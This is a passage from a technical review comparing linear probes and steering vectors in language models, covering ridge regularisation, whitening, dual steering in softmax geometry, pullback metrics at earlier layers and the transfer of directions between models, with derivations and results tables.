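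Much of that gain came from using different texts for probing and steering. The sentiment probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompt for both, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ then had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect, similar to the result for truthfulness.

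With matched texts, steering still worked best with a larger ridge than probing did in all six cases. The effects reversed only for truthfulness in Gemma, where the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than the mean difference. This was mainly because the matched prompts left out an instruction, which reduced the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19.

### How general is the separation?

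Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original comparison at ten layers of each model, using six directions instead of fourteen. The best range for steering lay further towards the mean difference than the best range for probing in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in 55 of these the two ranges did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The 60 results are not independent, because they come from only three models and two data sets.

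Rotating the activation towards a direction, instead of adding the direction to it, also gave the same order in the four of six cases where the comparison was possible. In the other two, the rotation changed the model's predictions too little to compare directions. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction steered 73% better than the mean difference in LLaMA and 40% better in Qwen when rotation was used. However, the method rotated some activations more than others, so intermediate directions got a larger push on the test questions than measurements on the neutral sentences indicated.

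The separation was weaker for a third concept, whether the model's answers to a factual question include a correct one. Steering towards "unknown" should make the model more likely to say "I don't know", which the researchers measured on questions it had answered wrongly and inconsistently. In LLaMA, the mean difference raised the abstention rate by 44 percentage points and the probe raised it by 32. The increases were 30 and 28 points in Qwen, and 18 points for both directions in Gemma. In some runs this probe had a ridge as large as 32τ, which may partly explain why it steered so well.

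The best ridge for probing also depends on the amount of data. The researchers estimated covariances in LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions from 2,944 answers or 1,000 reviews, so a small ridge left much of the sampling error in the probe. With more examples, the best ridge would probably be smaller, and the resulting direction would be further from the mean difference.

The truthfulness directions and tests all come from TruthfulQA, so we do not know how well the results would apply to other questions. Steering is measured as a change in log-probabilities, which can be large without changing the model's answer.

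### Why this does not refute whitening

We expect the best directions for probing and steering to differ in ordinary coordinates. Under the whitening account, a probe becomes a suitable steering vector only after it is multiplied by a covariance, as in the activation-pattern identity derived earlier. If the Euclidean inner product correctly converted probes into steering vectors, a researcher could steer with the best probe unchanged, but the truthfulness results are evidence against this.

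Converting a probe in the ridge family requires no new experiment, because multiplying w_λ by Σ_W + λI gives back the mean difference, whose steering effect Sadeghi and Becker had already measured. For truthfulness, the mean difference has between 1.6 and 4.8 times the effect of the direction at λ = τ. For sentiment with the original texts, it has at most 1.3 times the effect.

Multiplying by Σ_W without the ridge would give a different vector. It would scale the part of Δμ along an eigenvector with variance e by e/(e + λ), removing most of the low-variance part. The intermediate directions that steer better than the mean difference shrink its high-variance part instead. This suggests that the unregularised conversion might steer less well, but Sadeghi and Becker did not test it.

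They did test a more specific prediction. Suppose that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ. A push of strength a along w_λ then has an effect proportional to a·cos(w_λ, Δμ). If a_λ is the strength at which w_λ reaches the permitted side effect, and S is the steering effect at that strength, then

S(λ) / S(Δμ) ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ) cos(w_λ, Δμ).

The right-hand side uses only the cosines and the divergences on neutral text. Each cell below gives the predicted ratio, then the measured one.

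| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 1.11 / 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 1.07 | 0.58 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 1.21 | 1.12 / 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.63 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 1.42 | 1.19 / 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.27 | 0.86 / 1.16 |

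Across all 14 directions, the predicted and measured curves had correlations between 0.91 and 1.00, and the predicted best range for steering matched the measured one in all six cases. Both curves generally rise as the direction turns towards Δμ, so comparing their values is a stricter test than correlation. The values agree well for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen at the two larger ridges, but the prediction is only about half the measured effect for truthfulness in Gemma. It is also too low for sentiment, so the part of the push perpendicular to Δμ must have some effect there.

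Even if the assumption were exactly right, Δμ need not be the best steering direction. For a small push, the divergence on neutral text is approximately proportional to a²wᵀFw, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction. At a fixed divergence, the effect is then proportional to

(w·Δμ) / √(wᵀFw).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest at w = F⁻¹Δμ if F is invertible. Δμ is therefore the best direction only if it is an eigenvector of F.

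### Evidence from other probes

All the probes in the ridge family are computed from a formula. No one seems to have multiplied the weights of a probe trained by logistic regression by an activation covariance and steered with the result. The activation patterns of Mehrafarin and Konstas's logistic probes nearly matched the mean differences, so we expect such vectors to steer much like the mean difference in their models, though a maximum-margin probe could give a different vector.

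In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) report a result that at first seems to conflict with the preference for large ridges. They fitted least-squares probes for people's birth years in LLaMA-2-7B. As the ridge grows, the direction of such a probe approaches that of the covariance between the activations and the birth year, which for a concept with two values would be the direction of the mean difference. To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along it with that of another person's, and measured how close the model's predicted decade of birth was to the second person's.

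The intervention worked best at an intermediate ridge and got worse beyond it. The mean squared error was 7.1 with the best ridge. Without a ridge, it was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A direction trained directly to make the intervention succeed reached an error of 6.4. That direction was 26 degrees from the probe with the best ridge and 85 degrees from the probe without a ridge.

However, this intervention uses each direction as both a probe and a steering vector. The activation's dot product with the direction determines how far to move the activation along that direction. We should therefore expect an intermediate ridge to do best, even if the covariance direction is better for steering alone.

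Emneby and colleagues also did not compare directions with side effects held equal. The activations had a variance of 0.02 along the probe trained without a ridge penalty and 3.8 along the best ridge probe. Swapping two people's components along the probe without a ridge penalty would typically move an activation less than a tenth as far as swapping them along the ridge probe, which could explain much of its lack of effect.

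Sampling error is another possible explanation in LLaMA-2, where the researchers had only 8,000 examples for 4,096 dimensions. They ruled out sampling error in a small transformer by fitting probes to every possible input of up to eight tokens. Steering with the probe fitted without a ridge still had almost no effect. But 92% of that probe's squared weight was on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error.

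*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along a mean difference is more likely to change a model's behaviour when the two classes separate clearly along that line. This also appears to conflict with the Gemma results. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.60 (chance is 0.5), but its steering effect was 0.56, close to Qwen's 0.60. Clear separation may still help predict which concepts a researcher can steer, but steering can work without it. Unrelated variation along the mean difference makes the classes overlap, but it does not change the vector that the researcher adds.

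These comparisons mostly concern single directions, although a concept may occupy several. Li and colleagues found that a second probe, perpendicular to the first, still detected truthfulness better than chance. *WAQS* (2026) replaces the linear probe with a quadratic one for steering. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7B, it scored 20.4 for truth and informativeness combined, compared with 13.3–19.3 for methods that use constant steering vectors. The improvement over the highest-scoring of these is small, but it suggests that a fixed vector may not be the best way to steer.

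### Moving directions between models

The difference between a probe and a displacement also matters when a researcher transfers a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models, using 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. If h_A and h_B are the activations of models A and B for the same text, the two maps are

h_B ≈ Mh_A + b and h_A ≈ Nh_B + c.

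Adding δ to h_A changes the prediction for h_B by Mδ, so a steering vector δ becomes Mδ. For a probe, substituting the second map gives

w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c,

so the probe becomes Nᵀw. The constant w·c changes every score equally and does not affect the AUROC.

Across twelve cases, one for each combination of concept and ordered pair of models, the transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own mean difference, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of the 12 cases.

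Using the wrong rule greatly weakened the transferred directions when Gemma was one of the models. Mean differences transferred from Gemma had 62–81% of the target's own steering effect under the rule for displacements, but between −13% and 7% under the rule for probes. Probes transferred to Gemma kept 86–91% of the above-chance AUROC under the rule for probes, but at most 17% under the rule for displacements.

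These results are good evidence that probes and displacements transform differently. The two rules would be the same if the map between models were a rotation, so the researchers also fitted the best orthogonal map to the neutral texts. This map transferred probes about as well as the probe rule did in ten of the twelve cases. The researchers did not steer with vectors transferred by this map, so we don't know whether a rotation would be enough for displacements.

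It is less certain that directions transfer between models better for reading a concept than for changing it. An AUROC close to 1 can hide a loss of separation between the classes. When separation is measured as the distance between the classes in standard deviations, the transferred probes kept only 65–79% of it and did better than the mean differences in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also explained just 13–47% of the variance on texts about the concepts, compared with 48–70% on neutral texts, so they may account for some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

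The transfers to Gemma also show that a Euclidean cosine between steering vectors can be misleading. The sentiment vectors from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but they steered the model the same way, with 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's mean difference appears to have a large component that affects the cosine but neither separates the classes nor steers the model. Adjusting the directions for covariance, with ridges of 32τ for LLaMA and 100τ for Qwen, raised the cosines to 0.50 and 0.64.

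## Should the inner product depend on the context or on later layers?

The causal inner product uses the same matrix for every text. As the earlier example with "friend" showed, steering with it preserves the odds within each English–French pair but not the total probability of French. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues therefore judge a steering method by its effect on the model's whole probability distribution. Their matrix is also a covariance of unembeddings, but it weights each token by its probability in the current context.

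### Two sets of coordinates for one prediction

We can write the softmax as

P(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ(y) − A(λ)), with A(λ) = log Σ_y exp(λ·γ(y)).

The function A is the log-normaliser. Its gradient is the average unembedding under the model's prediction,

φ(λ) = ∇A(λ) = Σ_y P(y | λ)γ(y) = E[γ | λ],

which Park and colleagues call the dual coordinate of λ. If the unembeddings vary in every direction, no two embeddings have the same φ, so either vector specifies the prediction.

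A straight line between two embeddings is generally a curve in the dual coordinates, and vice versa. Park and colleagues illustrate this with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. At the midpoint between the embeddings of "a black dog" and "a white dog", the model gives more probability to a picture of a black-and-white dog, which fits both captions. It instead splits the probability among pictures that fit either caption when the midpoint is taken in the dual coordinates.

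The usual way to steer with a probe β is to add it to the embedding, λ_t = λ₀ + tβ. Dual steering adds it to the dual coordinate instead:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

This removes the type mismatch described in the first section, because differences between average unembeddings transform like probes. Dual steering therefore gives the same predictions in every equivalent version of a model, while adding β to λ does not.

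### What dual steering minimises

Theorem 3.1 of the paper considers all embeddings with a chosen probe score, β·λ = c. It asks which of them changes the prediction least, as measured by the KL divergence from the original distribution P₀ to the new one. As a function of λ, this divergence is

KL(P₀ ‖ P_λ) = A(λ) − λ·φ(λ₀) + constant,

and its gradient is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At a minimum, the gradient must be perpendicular to every movement that keeps β·λ fixed, so it must be a multiple of β. Any minimum is therefore a dual steering step.

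The second half of the theorem concerns side effects and needs a stronger premise, concept factorisation. The vocabulary again consists of counterfactual pairs and neutral words. A distribution is concept-factorisable if it has the form

P(word w of pair i) = P^W(w) P^Z(i) and P(neutral word y) = P^Z(y).

The concept distribution P^W divides every pair in the same proportion, and the off-target distribution P^Z gives the total for each pair and the probability of each neutral word. An ideal intervention would change P^W and leave P^Z alone. Under this premise,

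KL(P₀ ‖ P_λ) = m₀ KL(P₀^W ‖ P_λ^W) + KL(P₀^Z ‖ P_λ^Z),

where m₀ is the original probability of all the pairs together. If the probe's score alone determines P^W, the first term is the same for every embedding with the chosen score. Minimising the total change then also minimises the off-target change.

Swapping the two distributions in the divergence breaks this argument, because the first term is then multiplied by the new probability of the pairs. Moving probability from the pairs to neutral words can then lower the total. Park and colleagues use this to explain why adding a vector to the embedding often raises the probability of unrelated words.

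The premise would hold for every embedding with a given nonzero score only if all the pairs had exactly the same unembedding difference. Parallel differences would not be enough, and those of real pairs are only roughly parallel. The first half of the theorem does not depend on factorisation, so dual steering still minimises the total change in the prediction for a given probe score.

### From a dual step to whitening

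For a small step, the change in φ is the Hessian of A times the change in λ. The Hessian is the covariance of the unembeddings under the current prediction, so

Cov(γ | λ)Δλ = εβ, or Δλ = ε Cov(γ | λ)⁻¹β.

Park and colleagues derive the first equation but do not connect it to the causal inner product. To see the connection, set λ = 0. Every logit is then zero, every token is equally likely, and the covariance becomes the uniform Cov(γ). If β is a word direction γ̄, the step is

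Δλ = ε Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄,

which is the steering vector from the causal inner product. Fixed whitening is thus the softmax geometry of a context that makes all tokens equally likely, and ordinary text hardly ever comes close to that.

In the four-token example, the matrix changes with the context in a simple way. Each word is γ = g(1, 0) + l(1, 1), with g for gender and l for language, and these remain independent under the softmax for every λ. Hence

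Cov(γ | λ) = Var(g | λ)(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + Var(l | λ)(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ.

Gender and language are orthogonal under the inverse of this matrix in every context. The context only sets the two scales that the original theory left free in the matrix D. At λ = (−3, 3), for example, "king" and "roi" each have a probability of almost 50%, so language is undecided (variance 1) and gender is nearly settled (variance 0.01). The condition number rises from 7 to about 400, and the cosine between king→reine and male→female rises from 0.71 to 0.995.

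When one token dominates, both variances approach zero. The table shows the step for the gender direction (1, 0), with and without the ridge term of 0.005 that Park and colleagues use.

| Context λ | Probability of "king" | Covariance relative to λ = 0 | Step without ridge | Direction with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25% | 1 | 1 × (1, −1) | (1, −1.00) |
| (−0.5, 0) | 53% | 0.79 | 1.3 × (1, −1) | (1, −0.99) |
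| (−3, 0) | 99.5% | 0.0099 | 101 × (1, −1) | (1, −0.66) |
| (−5, 0) | 99.99% | 0.00018 | 5,507 × (1, −1) | (1, −0.04) |

Without a ridge, the step keeps its direction but becomes very large, whereas adding a ridge turns it towards the probe, (1, 0). So when the model is very confident, regularised dual steering starts out almost like ordinary steering.

### How much does the context add?

The four-token model has no neutral words, so it can't show any difference in direction between dual steering and fixed whitening. Adding "friend" at (−1, −1) lets the model show such a difference. The new vocabulary still satisfies the factorisation premise, and the uniform inverse covariance still sends the gender direction to a multiple of (1, −1). We can steer from λ = (−0.5, 0) until the female word has 95% of each pair's probability.

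| | Start | Add γ̄ | Fixed whitening | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final λ | (−0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, −2) | (1.5, −2.09) |
| "king" and "queen" | 55% | 5% | 63% | 66% |
| "roi" and "reine" | 20% | 94% | 23% | 20% |
| "friend" | 24% | 1% | 13% | 14% |
| Off-target KL divergence | 0 | 1.83 | 0.044 | 0.041 |

Dual steering keeps the total probability of French words exactly constant. The second coordinate of each unembedding is 1 for French and −1 for English, and adding a multiple of (1, 0) to φ doesn't change the average of that coordinate. Dual steering cannot preserve the probability of "friend", because in this model the odds of "friend" against the two English royal words depend only on the gender score.

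Fixed whitening achieves nearly all of the improvement here. The gap between fixed and context-dependent whitening could be larger with a real vocabulary, because in some contexts a model can put almost all its probability on words whose covariance is very different from that of the whole vocabulary. But an experiment can only show that the context matters if it includes the fixed vector for comparison, and the published test of dual steering doesn't include it.

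### Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues steered the final-layer embeddings of Gemma-3-4B, a language model from Google, using contexts from a large collection of web text. They built more than 300 word pairs for concepts such as verb→third person and English→French. They kept contexts whose three most likely tokens all belonged to the same side of a concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. For MetaCLIP-2, they used images instead of words, for concepts such as dog→cat and yellow→green.

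They tracked three side effects as the probability of the target concept rose towards 1: the total probability of the counterfactual pairs, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution, and the change in the ranking of off-target outputs. The only baseline was adding the same vector to λ. Dual steering preserved the off-target distribution better overall for both models, but the paper shows the results only as curves and gives no average improvement.

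In one example, the context ends with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering towards the third person put much of the probability on "to" at intermediate strengths, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". In MetaCLIP-2, ordinary steering from cat to dog temporarily made a picture containing both animals the top result.

Dual steering had a smaller advantage over ordinary steering when the probe was the mean difference between embeddings than when it was the mean difference between dual coordinates. A difference between embeddings is already a displacement, so adding it to an embedding involves no type mismatch, whereas a difference between dual coordinates has the type of a probe. With the embedding difference, ordinary steering kept the total probability of the pairs stable and the off-target divergence low for several concepts, though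 the rankings could still shift. Some of the advantage of dual steering may therefore come from correcting the type of the vector, which a fixed matrix can also do.

The probes did not fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions either, because the probe score alone did not determine the concept probability. At a given score, embeddings on the dual steering path usually had a lower concept probability than embeddings of real test contexts.

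### Computing the inverse map

No simple formula recovers λ from φ, and some values of φ have no corresponding λ. Because φ is an average of unembeddings, it must stay inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. If the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", the covariance has no variation along father→mother, and the equation for the step has no solution.

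Park and colleagues get around this by taking many small steps. At each one they solve

(Cov(γ | λ) + αI)v = β

with α = 0.005, move a fixed distance along v and recompute the covariance. When the probe points along a direction without variance, the ridge lets the step move towards less certain predictions, where the concept can vary again. The cosine between the actual change in φ and β was low at first, increased over the early steps, and fell again as φ approached another part of the boundary. The ridge also makes the result depend on coordinates, as it does for a fixed covariance.

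Forming the covariance and solving the system directly takes on the order of kd² + d³ operations per step, with k tokens and d dimensions. The conjugate gradient method needs only products of the covariance with vectors, which take about nkd operations for n iterations. Park and colleagues give sizes of about 262,000 tokens and 2,000 dimensions, and found 20 iterations sufficient, which reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 100. They also kept only the 20,000 most likely tokens, with very little error. Fixed whitening still takes far less computation, because it needs only one matrix inversion for all contexts.

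### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

Researchers usually steer at intermediate layers, where no softmax acts directly on the activation h. The later layers turn h into the final embedding, λ = f(h). A small push δh changes λ by about Jδh, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The change in the prediction is therefore about

KL ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh, with G = JᵀCov(γ | λ)J.

The matrix G is the pullback metric. A final-layer probe β becomes q = Jᵀβ, because the push changes its score by β·Jδh = q·δh. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, the smallest change in the prediction for a given change in the score comes from δh proportional to G⁻¹q. If J and the covariance are invertible, then

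JG⁻¹q = J J⁻¹Cov(γ | λ)⁻¹J⁻ᵀJᵀβ = Cov(γ | λ)⁻¹β,

so the push at the earlier layer produces exactly the dual step at the last one.

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on three changes of verb form. They computed G exactly in GPT-2 Small and approximated it with 50 directions in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each entry below is another method's median off-target KL divergence divided by the pullback method's, at the same concept probability.

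| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Inference-time intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Same procedure with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five baselines, chosen separately for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The third row is the cleanest evidence for the metric because both versions follow the same iterative procedure. The gain is moderate and uneven. Mean differences had smaller side effects in about 30% of cases, and the comparisons leave out cases where either method failed to reach the target. The results for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. About three-quarters of the way through these models, the gain over the identity matrix was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues did not test a fixed inverse covariance.

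Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, also finds that the benefit shrinks near the output. He reports much larger ratios because he used a different measure, the sum of the KL divergences between successive small steps towards a matched change. Pullback steps accumulated about 11 to 127 times less divergence than Euclidean steps. Across 11 models, the median ratio of measured to predicted advantage for single steps was 0.97. The measured advantage fell further below the prediction as the steps became larger, as expected from a local approximation.

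The metric need not change with every text. Picozzi averaged G over four reference prompts and used it to compute one push from four other prompts. He then applied this push unchanged to eight unseen prompts. Its average effect on them was in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength. The push also changed the continuations of the reference prompts only about a sixth to a third as much as a Euclidean push did. These were small tests on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but they suggest that a fixed matrix can be useful if it comes from real predictions.

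At the last layer, such an average is related to the frequency-weighted covariance discussed earlier. If we take token frequencies from the model's average predictions, the law of total variance gives

Cov_freq(γ) = E[Cov(γ | λ)] + Cov(φ(λ)),

with the average and the second covariance taken over contexts. The first term describes uncertainty within a context, which is what steering can change cheaply. The second describes how average predictions differ between contexts. Whitening with word frequencies mixes the two.

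### Restricting probes to directions that affect the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use the same matrix to ask why a direction that detects a concept may fail to steer. They measure a concept by the total probability P of a set of related tokens. To first order, a push v changes P by the covariance, under the current prediction, between membership of that set and the logit changes caused by v. This covariance is a product of three factors:

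- Capacity, √(vᵀGv), is the standard deviation of the logit changes.
- Responsiveness is the standard deviation of set membership, √(P(1 − P)). It is small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain.
- Alignment is the correlation between the logit changes and membership of the set.

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, capacity was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 effective directions, about 1% of the dimensions. The best direction for promoting a concept varied with the context. A direction computed in one context kept less than 10% of its alignment in another context at early layers, and at most 40% at later layers. This is the strongest evidence here that no single steering vector is close to the best one in every context.

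Shafran and Geva nevertheless improved steering with a fixed subspace. They averaged G over labelled examples and positions, took the leading eigenvectors, and trained a linear probe restricted to their span. With 128 eigenvectors, the median steering score, which combines concept expression with fluency, was higher than with ordinary probes by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, so researchers could already get most of this improvement by steering with the mean difference instead of a probe.

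Keeping the directions with the largest capacity and shrinking them with the rule G⁻¹q serve different goals, so the two don't contradict each other. Suppose G = diag(100, 1) and q = (10, 2), and we want to raise the concept score by 1.

| Direction | Length needed | Change in the prediction, ½δhᵀGδh |
|---|---|---|
| High-capacity axis, (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Pulled-back probe, q | 0.10 | 0.46 |
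| G⁻¹q = (0.1, 2) | 0.40 | 0.10 |

G⁻¹q needs a push four times as long as the high-capacity axis does, but disturbs the prediction only a fifth as much. If the directions that the restricted probes leave out had no effect at all, tuning the strength would compensate for them, so the gain must have another source. Long pushes along those directions may do damage that the local approximation misses, or the restriction may change the useful part of the probe during training.

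### More separable concepts than dimensions

A context-dependent matrix does not remove the earlier limit of d mutually orthogonal concept directions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on this limit in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They argue that when a model has more independent concepts than dimensions, steering one concept must affect others, even with a perfectly estimated vector.

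The argument proves that some interference is unavoidable, but not that it is large. The earlier formula for the root-mean-square cosine between whitened tokens also gives the minimum for any set of concept directions. With 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many concepts, this minimum is 0.015. The squared cosines between one concept and all the others would still sum to about 9 on average, so the small effects can add up. But many of those concepts will have almost no probability in a given context, so changing their log-odds slightly would hardly affect the output.

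The hypothesis also concerns which effects of steering one can predict. The axis of the cylinder is the difference between a text's original representation and one that expresses the target concept. A general steering vector has one part along this axis and one perpendicular to it, and Gao and colleagues summarise the perpendicular variation in a plane. The perpendicular part helps produce the concept in some sectors of the plane and delays or suppresses it in others. They argue that one can predict the size of this part but not whether it helps, because different combinations of more than d concepts can add up to the same axis.

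The experiments covered 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. At the Gemma layer shown in the main results, shrinking the perpendicular part meant that the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the output also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. At the same layer, two texts with similar axes did not tend to need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034), though noise in judging when a concept first appears could also weaken this correlation.

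Their direct picture of the cylinder is less convincing. To find its axis, they optimised 20 steering vectors, each starting from a different multiple of the original difference, and took the direction in which the results varied most. The starting points already lie on a single line, so a dominant axis could appear even if the optimisation barely changed them.

The theorem assumes that a researcher knows only the axis and the steering vector, so it does not rule out predicting the effect of steering on a particular text. Someone who also has the Jacobian and the current prediction can use Shafran and Geva's formula to calculate the first-order effect, including whether the push promotes or suppresses the concept. This calculation becomes less reliable for the long pushes that steering often requires, and the researcher has to repeat it along the way.
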